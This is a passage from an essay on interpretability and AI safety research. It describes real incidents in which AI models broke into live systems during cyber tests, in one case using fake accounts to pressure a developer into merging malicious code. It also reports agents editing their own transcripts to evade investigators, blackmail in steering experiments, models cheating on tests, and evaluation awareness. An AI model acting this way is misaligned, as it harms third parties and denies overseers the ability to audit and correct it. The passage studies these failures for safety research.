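The Anthropic team that did this work has also moved from full reverse-engineering to research that could produce useful results within 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

One reason is concern about monitorability, or how well people can catch a model's misbehaviour by watching its outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read a model's activations while it works, and will need them before black-box monitoring becomes unreliable.

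The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which could prevent flaws instead of detecting them later. But its most pressing reason for the change is that Claude and other models have started to cause real incidents, and someone has to work out why.

### Investigating real incidents

Investigating an incident after it happens can help prevent the next one. The incidents of 2026 were useful warnings because they were recoverable.

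In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. To look for further cases, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This was black-box work, and it would have been hard to do any other way at that scale.

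Interpretability can help more with explaining why a model acted as it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that believed it was in a simulation calls for a different remedy from one that suspected the systems were real and talked itself into continuing. The transcript may not show which happened, because a model engaged in motivated reasoning writes down its justification, which may not be the cause of its action. Lindsey says that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the interpretability team has invested heavily in them.

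A more serious incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

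Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because better training had made them safer or because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic's steering experiments had addressed the same question for Sonnet 4.5. More than a year later, with better tools and a real incident to study, the two organisations still could not settle it.

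Interpretability seems to have played no part in the investigation of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to edit or delete those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. That is a good reason to want evidence that an agent can't rewrite. Yet according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "interpretability", "activation" or "mechanistic". The investigators could not even question the main model involved.

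That investigation shows how much partial tools depend on ordinary preparation. A company has to keep the model available, give investigators access to its internals, and have tools that work on agents with long transcripts, which DeepMind's team says most existing techniques handle poorly. The easiest way to prevent this incident was a black-box method. OpenAI said its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running.

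### When the proxy misleads

A method can do well on a proxy task without bringing anyone closer to the goal. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

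The hidden-goal exercise has a similar weakness. Investigators received a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious, so some investigators could succeed with little more than a clever text search. A developer worried about a real model won't have a small set of incriminating documents to search. The team still admires the exercise but doubts that these solutions would work on a model whose goal nobody had planted.

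Steering against evaluation awareness can itself cause misconduct. If researchers kept adjusting the steering direction to produce as much misconduct as possible, they would eventually find one that causes it, whether or not that direction had anything to do with tests. DeepMind's post therefore advises optimising the direction only to suppress the awareness, not to increase misconduct. More generally, it tells researchers to attack their own results, try them on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. This is sound advice, but it depends on someone noticing that the proxy has failed. With a capable deceptive model, the cases the proxy misses may be exactly those that nobody can observe.

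Measurable tasks may also draw effort away from understanding models. A team that uses a model's internals needs extra computing, software and expertise, and its method then has to outperform a simple prompt. If it doesn't, the team will probably drop the work, even if it taught them something about the model. The same tension applies to newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which use a model to describe activations in words but can't show which part of an activation led to a given description. DeepMind's team responds that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives can predict the smallest prompt change that would stop the deception, then try it. Testing such a prediction helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, even if the method isn't useful yet.

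### Whether the tools will last

Early results are more likely to arrive before the deadline, but they can also stop working before it. Partial tools rely on regularities in today's models, such as the tendency to represent concepts as directions, that future models may not share. If each new generation had a one-in-five chance of breaking a given tool, a tool that works now would have a 26% chance of still working after six generations.

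The team replies that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. It also expects most of the lasting value to come from methods, since an insight into one model rarely applies directly to a much later one. Researchers can try the same method on each new model and repair it when it fails, which should usually take less time than inventing another. These replies are strongest for a deadline two or three years away. For a deadline in the 2040s, a steering method from 2025 matters mainly for what researchers learned by developing it.

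Even a tool that lasts may give only one-sided evidence. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but a failure to find any "tells us little". A developer can use such a tool to stop a release, but not to show that a release is safe. Nanda thinks interpretability would justify the investment if it helped with the systems that come before superintelligence. That goal is narrower than Amodei's brain scan and much easier to reach by 2027.

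### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the most fundamental objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thinks that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and a ten-year limit would have made things worse. Ngo fears that pragmatic interpretability researchers will settle for engineering fixes, or drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies. But such evidence could be valuable under a deadline, since Amodei thought that only truly compelling evidence of danger might bring about a slowdown.

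Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with shaping its thinking, replied that many people believe modest improvements can substantially reduce the risk, and that several current lines of work could make the difference between catastrophe and survival. Much of the disagreement is about how effort changes the chance of success. Shah thinks the relationship follows an S-shaped curve, with progress mattering most when the outcome is in doubt. On a standard S-curve, an improvement that adds one percentage point to a 50% chance of success adds only about 0.04 points to a 1% chance. Ngo puts the risk of doom below 50%, so Shah finds it strange to consider engineering work nearly useless. Ngo replied that such work succeeds only with luck and can easily do harm, while principled science is more reliably good. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped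 create the risk.

This dispute affects daily work through the two-week limit. A researcher with three years has time for about 78 two-week trials. If each had an independent 3% chance of leading to something important, the chance of at least one success would be about 91%. But a researcher who always stops after two weeks will miss any discovery that needs six months of work before it shows promise. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected exploration might produce the biggest insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team recommends a longer limit where feedback is slow, as in designing new architectures.

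The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began with a question rather than a proxy task. According to the DeepMind post, someone on Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the steered model committed blackmail more often. Another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is, before finding a direction that might help make models harder to manipulate. Lindsey uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind's team attributes this success partly to excellent judgement and partly to being among the first to study each new Claude model, when there is still plenty to stumble on. Most researchers have neither advantage, so they may need stricter limits.

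The post advises researchers deciding what to work on next, and says that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. It assumes that most of the field still prefers curiosity-driven science, which the team admits is hard to judge. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic's team has also changed course. Long research that must be done in sequence can't catch up later if too few people continue it, and researchers such as Gao, who still aim for full understanding, have many fewer peers who share that goal than they did in 2024.

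## Using AI models to explain other models

Interpretability has few researchers and a great deal to explain. At five minutes each, a person would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years, to label the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Automated interpretability gives such work to AI models, which write or test explanations of other models' internals. It started with single neurons, and by 2025 AI agents were investigating whole models for hidden flaws. That is still a narrower job than planning and running a research project.

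### Labels by the million

In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the explanation of neurons in GPT-2. One model read passages where a neuron was most active and wrote a short explanation, such as "mentions of Texas". A second model received only that explanation and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. Explanations scored higher when these predictions were closer to the neuron's real activity, so poor explanations could be identified without a person reading them.

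A label can score well even if it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to any US state, but Texas is the only state in the test passages. The label "Texas" would score perfectly, but it would wrongly predict no response to a passage about Ohio. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this weakness, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes it up again.

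Researchers soon applied the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders, which come without names. A survey by Naseem (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists scale as the strength of model-written descriptions and difficulty of validation as their weakness. Scale makes this weakness worse, because if one label in ten were misleading, a set of 30 million would contain three million misleading labels, and nothing would distinguish them from the accurate ones.

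### Two features for "green"

A label may accurately describe when a feature is active but not what the feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe asking a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active features responded to similar passages, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

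The features differed in which downstream features they fed into. The feature that had no effect fed into features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the researchers instead asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature made the model give the code for blue.

They then tested whether an AI model could pick out the feature that mattered. They assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked each group from most to least likely to have that effect, and the researchers scored it as follows:

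normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) ÷ (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it saw only the passages, which are the usual basis for automatic labels. Information about downstream features helped, but a score of 0.355 still means the correct feature ranked 2.4 on average in a group of five, where guessing would average 3. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

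Mistaking one feature for another could matter in an audit. The same researchers found several features related to desperation and amplified each of them in Claude Haiku 4.5 during a test in which the model could commit blackmail. Only one feature made it do so. The others fed into features for discussing desperation, so a monitor built on one of those might flag a model reading a sad novel but miss cases where desperation is driving the model's behavior.

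### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does away with the fixed list of features and describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation at the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the gap between the original and the rebuilt version:

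error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text, and R is the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor learns to match the original activation through ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for text that leads to a smaller reconstruction error.

This formula does not require the text to be true, or even to be English. The two modules could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first train both modules on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training they also penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check for hidden codes, they shuffled the paragraphs of finished explanations, paraphrased them and translated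 them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic measures quality by the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models started at around 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and finished at 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps.

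### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

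In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. Circuit tracing, which doesn't depend on the NLA, supported this account.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model never mentions. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the explanations described a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned its suspicion there. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in conversations with real users.

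The percentages depend on how many points the researchers sample. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of describing a test, 22% of responses would count as aware with 50 samples, but 5% with 10. In the blackmail test, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, because 50 points can easily miss one remark in a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

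As expected, the rate tended to fall when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and fell when they steered the model away from evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that it has to be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to these changes. The distinction matters for safety because there is no reason to expect a model that only detects an odd format to behave worse once the format is normal.

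### Cost and speed

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Explaining one activation for each token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about five million tokens, and Anthropic considers it impractical to do this for longer transcripts. Agents' transcripts are often much longer, so an investigator has to decide in advance which parts to examine.

One remedy is to average the activations over a stretch of text and explain the average. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Averaging helped reveal that the model had made something up, because signs of the invention ran through the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and averaging diluted it. Averaging might also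 hide a brief plan to deceive.

In other respects NLAs suit a short deadline. The main training for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 chips, although a frontier model would need far more. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of its model with little loss, so a developer does not need to train a new NLA after every small update. The idea took longer to develop. Two researchers outside the project proposed a similar design in 2023, about three years before Anthropic used NLAs in an audit.

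### Agents that investigate a whole model

An auditing agent is an AI model that questions another model, uses tools to inspect it, and reports what seems to be wrong. Researchers test these agents on models with planted flaws.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested an agent on a model with a hidden motive. The model had learned about supposed flaws in the reward model, the automatic scorer used in training, and exploited them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic had earlier given the model to four human teams, and three found the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested agents on a similar model, with or without an NLA. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests.

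| Study | Agent's set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | One agent | 13% |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Many agents, with findings combined | 42% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | No NLA and no access to training data | Under 3% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | NLA, but no access to training data | 12–15% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
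| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the best extra tool | 58.0% |

The studies used different target models and standards of success, so the rates show what a tool added within each study but can't be used to rank agents from different studies.

Combining many agents raised the 2025 success rate from 13% to 42%. The gain is large, but four independent attempts at 13% each would have about the same chance, 43%, of at least one success. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and extra attempts add little if many agents fixate on the same wrong one. Someone also still has to recognise the correct report among the others. Agents with other jobs did better in the same project. One built tests for a behaviour the researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs it could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*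 also reports that another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The NLA result is impressive because the agents read the motive from the model's activations, without the ability to search the training data that earlier successes had relied on. But the researchers trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where previous work had already located the relevant feature. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth Anthropic chose for its other NLAs, mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Bazzani and Mossing have since built an NLA that reads 28 layers at once, and it performed about as well as or better than the single-layer version on most of their tests.

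### Why good tools can make an agent worse

In AuditBench, the most successful tools were black-box methods. The best one used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The agent then read the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

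White-box tools, which read a model's internals, helped with some models and hurt with others. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models by training them on either documents that described the behaviours or conversations that demonstrated them. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. For models trained on documents with the weaker method, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained with the stronger method, the same tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The tools therefore helped least with the models that were best at hiding, which are the models where a safety tool should help most.

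A tool can fail by giving the agent a false lead. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, which the agents wasted time pursuing, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Agents can also fail to follow a correct lead. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. One of its active features represented the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so stronger agents may follow such leads better.

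These benchmarks are also easier than a real audit. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the agent succeeds if any one of its ten final guesses is right. It would make ten guesses about a harmless model too. If an agent reported a flaw in 58% of flawed models and 10% of harmless ones, and one model in twenty was flawed, fewer than a quarter of its reports would be correct. Anthropic has designed a blind test that is closer to the real decision. A human auditor and an agent must identify the saboteurs among five models, two of which are harmless. The saboteurs don't try to hide, so the test covers only basic cases.

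### Plausible explanations that predict nothing

A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one because narrow training leaves unusual concepts, unrelated to the prompt, in a model's activations. An agent can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt itself.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations on ordinary mistakes. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the program's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names had misled it. The researchers collected well over a thousand such edits, only some of which changed the model's behaviour. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones did, either from the transcript alone or with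 an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when predictors could make more tool calls or read more activations. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The predictor had to guess the connection, which it could do from the transcript.

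Karvonen and colleagues also described the behaviour in each published NLA case study to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for likely explanations. For the replies in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 named the mismatched training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The NLA had led Anthropic to the right answer, but simply asking a chatbot might have done so too.

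This evidence weakens the case for using NLAs to choose between explanations more than the case for using them to notice that something is wrong. Editing the prompt could also have settled every question in the test. Interpretability tools matter most when no prompt edit can settle the question, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness changed a model's behaviour. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but it doesn't prove that NLAs would fail on those too.

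### Why reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth

NLA explanations often contain plainly false details. One described a passage about Korean history as citing a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

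Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can give the reconstructor enough information to identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a model plans to cheat only when the prompt mentions a grader. The description "the text mentions a grader" might be enough to rebuild the activation that encodes the plan, and it would receive a high reward even though it omits the plan.

Bazzani and Mossing found evidence of this problem. All their measures of usefulness rose steeply during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became worse at showing how the model solved maths problems and at revealing when a book was written. Adding a reward for true statements made the explanations substantially more accurate, but only as a brief final stage. Applying it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The judge could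 also reward only claims it could check against the text, which aren't the claims an auditor most needs to trust.

### What is cheap now, and what still needs checking

Automation has made it cheap to label features, describe activations and propose causes for strange behaviour. Some kinds of checking are now cheap too. Karvonen and colleagues ran 1,736 investigations, each with its own series of prompt edits, for about $1.90 each in Claude fees. About 40% of that paid for a separate AI judge to check whether the experiments supported the conclusion. The evidence came from rerunning the model and counting what it did, so it didn't depend on the investigator's or the judge's opinion.

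Claims about a model's internals need a similar test that doesn't rely on the explanation. The usual test is to change the activations, as in the replacement of Texas with California. NLAs make such changes easier to set up. When explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote them to say "mouse", turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the activation influenced the choice of rhyme, but not that the rest of the explanation was true. Other causes may also have influenced the rhyme, since the intervention failed about half the time.

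People also have to check the AI judges. Two of the NLA researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for their evaluation-awareness results and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This modest amount of work gave them reason to trust the grader's verdicts on thousands more. But they checked only whether an explanation described a test, not whether the model had recognised one, which nobody can observe directly.

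An explainer that might share the target's faults needs particular care. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so an auditor of a deceptive model would be reading text from a retrained copy of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy may still report honestly, because its training rewards complete descriptions. Their audit of the model with the hidden motive supports this, since its NLA revealed what the model had learned to conceal. But this evidence comes from one model with a planted flaw, and the NLA exposed the flaw in about one audit in seven.

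## Whether AI research labour closes the gap or widens it

An AI that can audit a model can also write code for training the next one, so AI labour can speed up capabilities research as well as interpretability. If interpretability research would otherwise miss its deadline, AI can help it finish in time only by helping it more than it helps capabilities research.

### Two feedback loops

*AI for AI safety*, a March 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes this contest in terms of a capability frontier and a safety range. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI that exists. The safety range covers the levels of capability that people can develop without losing control. The danger begins when the frontier moves outside the range.

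AI can drive both a capabilities loop and a safety loop. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which does the next round of development better. In the safety loop, people use AI that is already safe to widen the safety range, which gives them safe access to more capable AI that can widen the range further. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop can outpace the capabilities loop, or restrain it by helping people judge risks and hold back when necessary. Interpretability could help in both ways. A reliable scan would widen the safety range, and clear evidence that a model was deceiving its developer would be a reason to stop.

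Capabilities research has a built-in advantage because it produces better AI workers, which can then speed up further capabilities research. Interpretability research has to wait for those workers, and by the time they are available, developers can also use them to build more capable models.

Some people doubt that the safety loop can start at all. Carlsmith attributes roughly this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They think AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe without radical progress on alignment, and that human researchers can't make that progress unless they are first enhanced, for example through brain-computer interfaces. In their view, this would probably require a long global pause. Carlsmith replies that rejecting AI labour now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though also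 the most dangerous.

### The speed-up interpretability would need

Suppose that at today's speed, interpretability research has eight years of work left and capabilities research is three years from the deadline. AI starts to help both after one year, when interpretability has seven years of work left and capabilities has two. If capabilities research then doubles in speed, it does its last two years of work in one, and the deadline comes two years from now. To finish by then, interpretability research has one year to do seven years of work, so it must run seven times as fast as today.

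In general, the speed-up that interpretability needs is

c × (I − a) ÷ (C − a)

where I and C are the years of work left for interpretability and capabilities, a is the number of years before AI starts to help, and c is the speed-up in capabilities research. Here that is 2 × 7 ÷ 2, or 7. Whatever the value of c, interpretability has to speed up 3.5 times as much as capabilities.

| Change to the example | Deadline | Speed-up interpretability needs |
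|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2 | 7 times |
| The deadline moves back a year | Year 3 | 3.5 times |
| Interpretability includes a year of checking that AI can't speed up | Year 2 | No speed-up is enough |
| Both of these changes | Year 3 | 6 times |
| AI can't speed up half of the remaining capabilities work | Year 2.5 | 4.7 times |

Moving the deadline back a year halves the speed-up needed, because interpretability then has two years with AI help instead of one. If the work includes a year of checking that AI can't shorten, the original plan fails, because the checking fills the whole year between the arrival of AI help and the deadline, and the other six years of work would have to take no time. Capabilities research also has unavoidable delays, such as long training runs, which make the deadline easier for interpretability to meet.

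Speeding up capabilities and interpretability research equally would still shrink the gap between the deadline and the completion of interpretability research. Without AI, interpretability research in this example finishes five years after the deadline. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, the deadline would come after about 1.2 years and interpretability research would finish after about 1.7. A six-month pause in capabilities research would then close the gap, provided that interpretability researchers kept using AI during the pause.

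### How much AI speeds up research now

The doubling in the example is close to what METR found at Anthropic in October, where AI progress was about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain because much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Speed-ups in parts of the work are larger. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. These measures come from different months, but the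 speed-up is smaller for broader measures, falling from eight times for code to four for output and two for overall progress.

Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. The steps that nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole process, and Anthropic has found that human review of code is now a bottleneck. Scientists in other fields report similar bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 of them, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast in a 40-hour week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output.

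AI is best at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of three times, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't show that real training has become 52 times faster.

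A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher's choice had led to a detour, and asked models what they would have done. An AI judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore help when a project is stuck, but these results give little reason to let them direct one that is going well.

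OpenAI's results are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the systems that run trained models. If all research consisted of equally long tasks like the research tasks, and the agents' failures took up none of the researchers' time, this completion rate would make researchers about 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

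Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, even if it doesn't work alone.

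Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown since October, or it may have kept progress at its usual rate while improvements became harder to find. The October report is better evidence because it assessed the whole research process, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no measure of the effect. But a company writing a safety report would prefer to find no acceleration, since acceleration would suggest higher risk.

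For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses would badly hurt interpretability research, because researchers often have to abandon an attractive first explanation.

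None of these measurements covers interpretability separately. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose that companies track other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. Without such data, nobody can say whether interpretability is getting close to 3.5 times the speed-up that capabilities research gets.

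### Automated alignment researchers

The most encouraging result for safety research comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude agents were given the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap each method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. These were the lowest and highest scores expected.

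Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. If each of the two people worked 40 hours, the agents used about ten times as much labour. But agents can work in parallel, and a company can start more of them whenever it has the chips.

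The experiment shows that AI can search quickly for a solution once people have chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a method that worked only on the small models would not have prevented any harm, even with a high score.

A later, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covers ten known failures and compares automated researchers with 28 people, each of whom had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. Every task had a public benchmark or an automated auditing tool to measure success. The study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training, and the only other abilities it checked for damage were mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

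Developers also need interpretability least for these failures. An automated researcher would have no score to improve for faults that don't show up in a model's behaviour.

### Why capabilities could gain first

AI learns a task more easily when someone can tell whether it did the task well. In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith divides research by how hard it is to evaluate. Work that raises a number, such as the speed of a training program, is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary empirical science is harder, and conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking about it, is harder still. Capabilities research includes a lot of the first kind. Interpretability has some, such as reducing an autoencoder's error, but DeepMind's team found that it learned little about safety from a lower error. Testing a circuit by changing a model's activations is ordinary empirical science. Deciding whether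 a circuit amounts to a plan to deceive is partly conceptual.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* uses considerations like these to forecast the order in which ten fields will become ten times faster. Its author scored each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combined the scores with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and took a weighted average. A higher score means AI should speed up the field sooner. The table shows the overall scores and those for the two most heavily weighted factors, which are the quality of feedback and how far extra labour can help without extra computing.

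| Field | Overall | Feedback | Gain from labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and software for agents | 7.35 | 7.50 | 6.62 |
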